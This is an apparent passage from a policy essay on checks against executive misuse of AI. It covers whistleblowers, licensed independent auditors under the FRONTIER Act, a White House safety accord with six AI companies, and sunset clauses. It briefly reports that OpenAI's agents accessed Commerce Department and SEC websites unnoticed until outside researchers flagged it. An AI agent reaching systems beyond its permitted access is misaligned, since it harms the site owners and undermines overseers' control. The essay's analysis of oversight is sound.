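Whistleblowers could shorten the years of secrecy. Both Leicht and Forethought want stronger protection for them. Leicht would include people who work where AI companies and the defense industry meet, and Forethought especially wants people in secret programs to be able to speak to Congress.

An uncooperative executive has already tested the existing system. Intelligence employees can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who passes it to the agency head, who must send it to Congress. In August 2019 an employee complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. On the Justice Department's advice, the acting director of national intelligence didn't send the complaint to Congress. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told Congress that the complaint existed without revealing what it said. This allowed Congress to demand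 the complaint, which it received within about three weeks. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

The system worked only because one official found a way past the director, and he later lost his job for it. A law that let employees go straight to the committees would remove that dependence on a single official. It would still require someone willing to speak, and a government that replaced analysts with AI would have fewer such people.

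AI companies need whistleblowers too. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees warned managers, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, includes whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

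### Evaluators outside the government

Leicht puts the most hope in independent evaluators. If outside groups test AI better than the NSA does, the agency can no longer argue that it alone has the expertise. These groups also need no clearance to study a model that a company gives them. He thinks many officials would be glad to hand the job over, since they don't want to have to deal with every strange new AI risk.

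Outsiders have already found problems that AI companies missed. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, noticed this when OpenAI had not.

The main bill on the subject is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It is a narrower, stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act, with three sponsors from each party (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In early September, it was waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

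The bill would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organizations. Each of the very largest developers would hire one to check whether its safety plan was adequate and whether it was following the plan. The organization would get enough access to do this and would report its audits to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for frontier AI because it doesn't fix detailed technical standards in law.

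Licensing keeps out incompetent or friendly auditors, but it also gives the executive branch a way to punish an honest one. If an auditor reported that the NSA had pressed a company to weaken a model's refusal of illegal orders, the Commerce Department might decline to renew the auditor's license. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing the department to revoke a license only for stated reasons and giving the auditor a right to appeal in court.

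Another part of the bill would better withstand a hostile administration. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), state attorneys general could choose to receive reports of serious incidents and could sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Voters elect most state attorneys general, and the president can't fire any of them. If the US Justice Department protected a favored company, California or Texas could still sue it. By contrast, DLA Piper warns that the earlier draft could override several state laws on AI developers, including three on frontier models.

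If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, it would do little to restrain the NSA directly, because the bill's duties fall on developers. A company could pass every audit while an agency used its model to profile protesters. The bill also lets companies omit information from their public reports when national security requires it. This exception is sensible for a list of software flaws, but it would be easy to interpret too broadly.

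Leicht's other suggestion, which bears more directly on security agencies, is to copy the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence but doesn't write the rules. An AI version could establish what had happened before an intelligence agency took over the case. He would be even happier if private groups had the same power. They would also be safer from presidential interference than a government board. Trump removed a member of the transportation board in May 2025.

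Evaluators may also struggle to keep up. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An evaluator a year behind would be poorly equipped to scrutinize the NSA.

### Who audits under the White House Accord?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed a two-page agreement with the heads of six AI companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later statements list as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it creates no legal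 duties.

The companies choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditing firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them, or accept an audit so narrow that it missed the main risks. Desai runs an auditing firm that would profit from stricter standards, but she is right that the Accord leaves these points undefined.

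The results go to the company's own board. As Görgen notes, no public authority receives them or can impose a penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but didn't name any.

| | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's arrangement with METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The company | The company, from a list of licensed organizations | The company |
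| Who sees the results | A committee of the company's board | CAISI | The public, because METR will publish its assessments |
| What follows a failure | The committee should make sure the company fixes it | Federal or state lawsuits over violations of the act | Bad publicity, and whatever the company decides to do |

Anthropic's arrangement goes further than the Accord requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team has begun to get access similar to an employee's, and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. The company's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to pay for them.

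That partnership shows how hard it is to keep evaluators independent. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. On the day they announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and organization leaders published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture already helped its clients adopt Claude, so it would be a poor fit under that rule, though it may still do careful technical work.

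On December 3 the six companies agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The White House said board committees would "aim" to meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

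The government officials who met the companies matter more for state power than the dates do. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that held the meeting, and one of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's case for treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February, to work out how the government should handle AI.

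The Accord could keep working without the executive branch's help, because the companies hire the auditors and their boards read the reports. But it restrains only the companies, and none of its four layers covers what an agency does with a model. Because it names no penalty, officials who thought a company had broken its commitments could choose the penalty themselves. They already have export controls and supply-chain designations. An auditor with large federal contracts might also hesitate to clear a company that the White House wanted to punish.

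### Expiry dates

Most of these checks require somebody to act against the executive, but a law with an expiration date ends unless Congress renews it. Opponents of the PATRIOT Act provision behind the phone-records program only had to block its renewal in the Senate, and it expired on June 1, 2015. The ban on bulk collection became law the next day. Congress let the provision lapse again in March 2020 and didn't revive it.

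De Mooy would use the same device for AI. If the agencies that review models repeatedly failed to report, their authority would expire unless Congress renewed it. Forethought recommends expiry dates for any government-led AI project, along with outside audits. Expiry dates make Congress's slowness an advantage, because authority ends if Congress does nothing, and a president can't veto that. But a useful power might lapse during a crisis, or Congress might keep renewing it without much thought, as it did several times with the phone-records provision before the leak.

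Leicht wants Congress to pass a basic AI law soon, even an imperfect one, because officials are more hesitant to act alone when Congress appears to be paying attention. He admits that none of his remedies is "government-proof" against a truly hostile administration, but he doesn't expect the worst case. He thinks many officials take control of AI reluctantly and would accept an alternative. That seems right about a Treasury secretary worried about small banks, but it is less reassuring about the kind of president these laws most need to restrain, one who wants to stay in power.

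Such a president could ignore an expired law, as Bush ignored FISA in 2001. But the NSA needed the phone companies' help to run that program, and one of them, Qwest, refused to hand over its customers' records without a court order. An AI company whose legal protection has expired has a similar reason to refuse, because its customers can sue it for helping with illegal surveillance. When the phone companies' customers sued, however, Congress gave the companies retroactive immunity in 2008.
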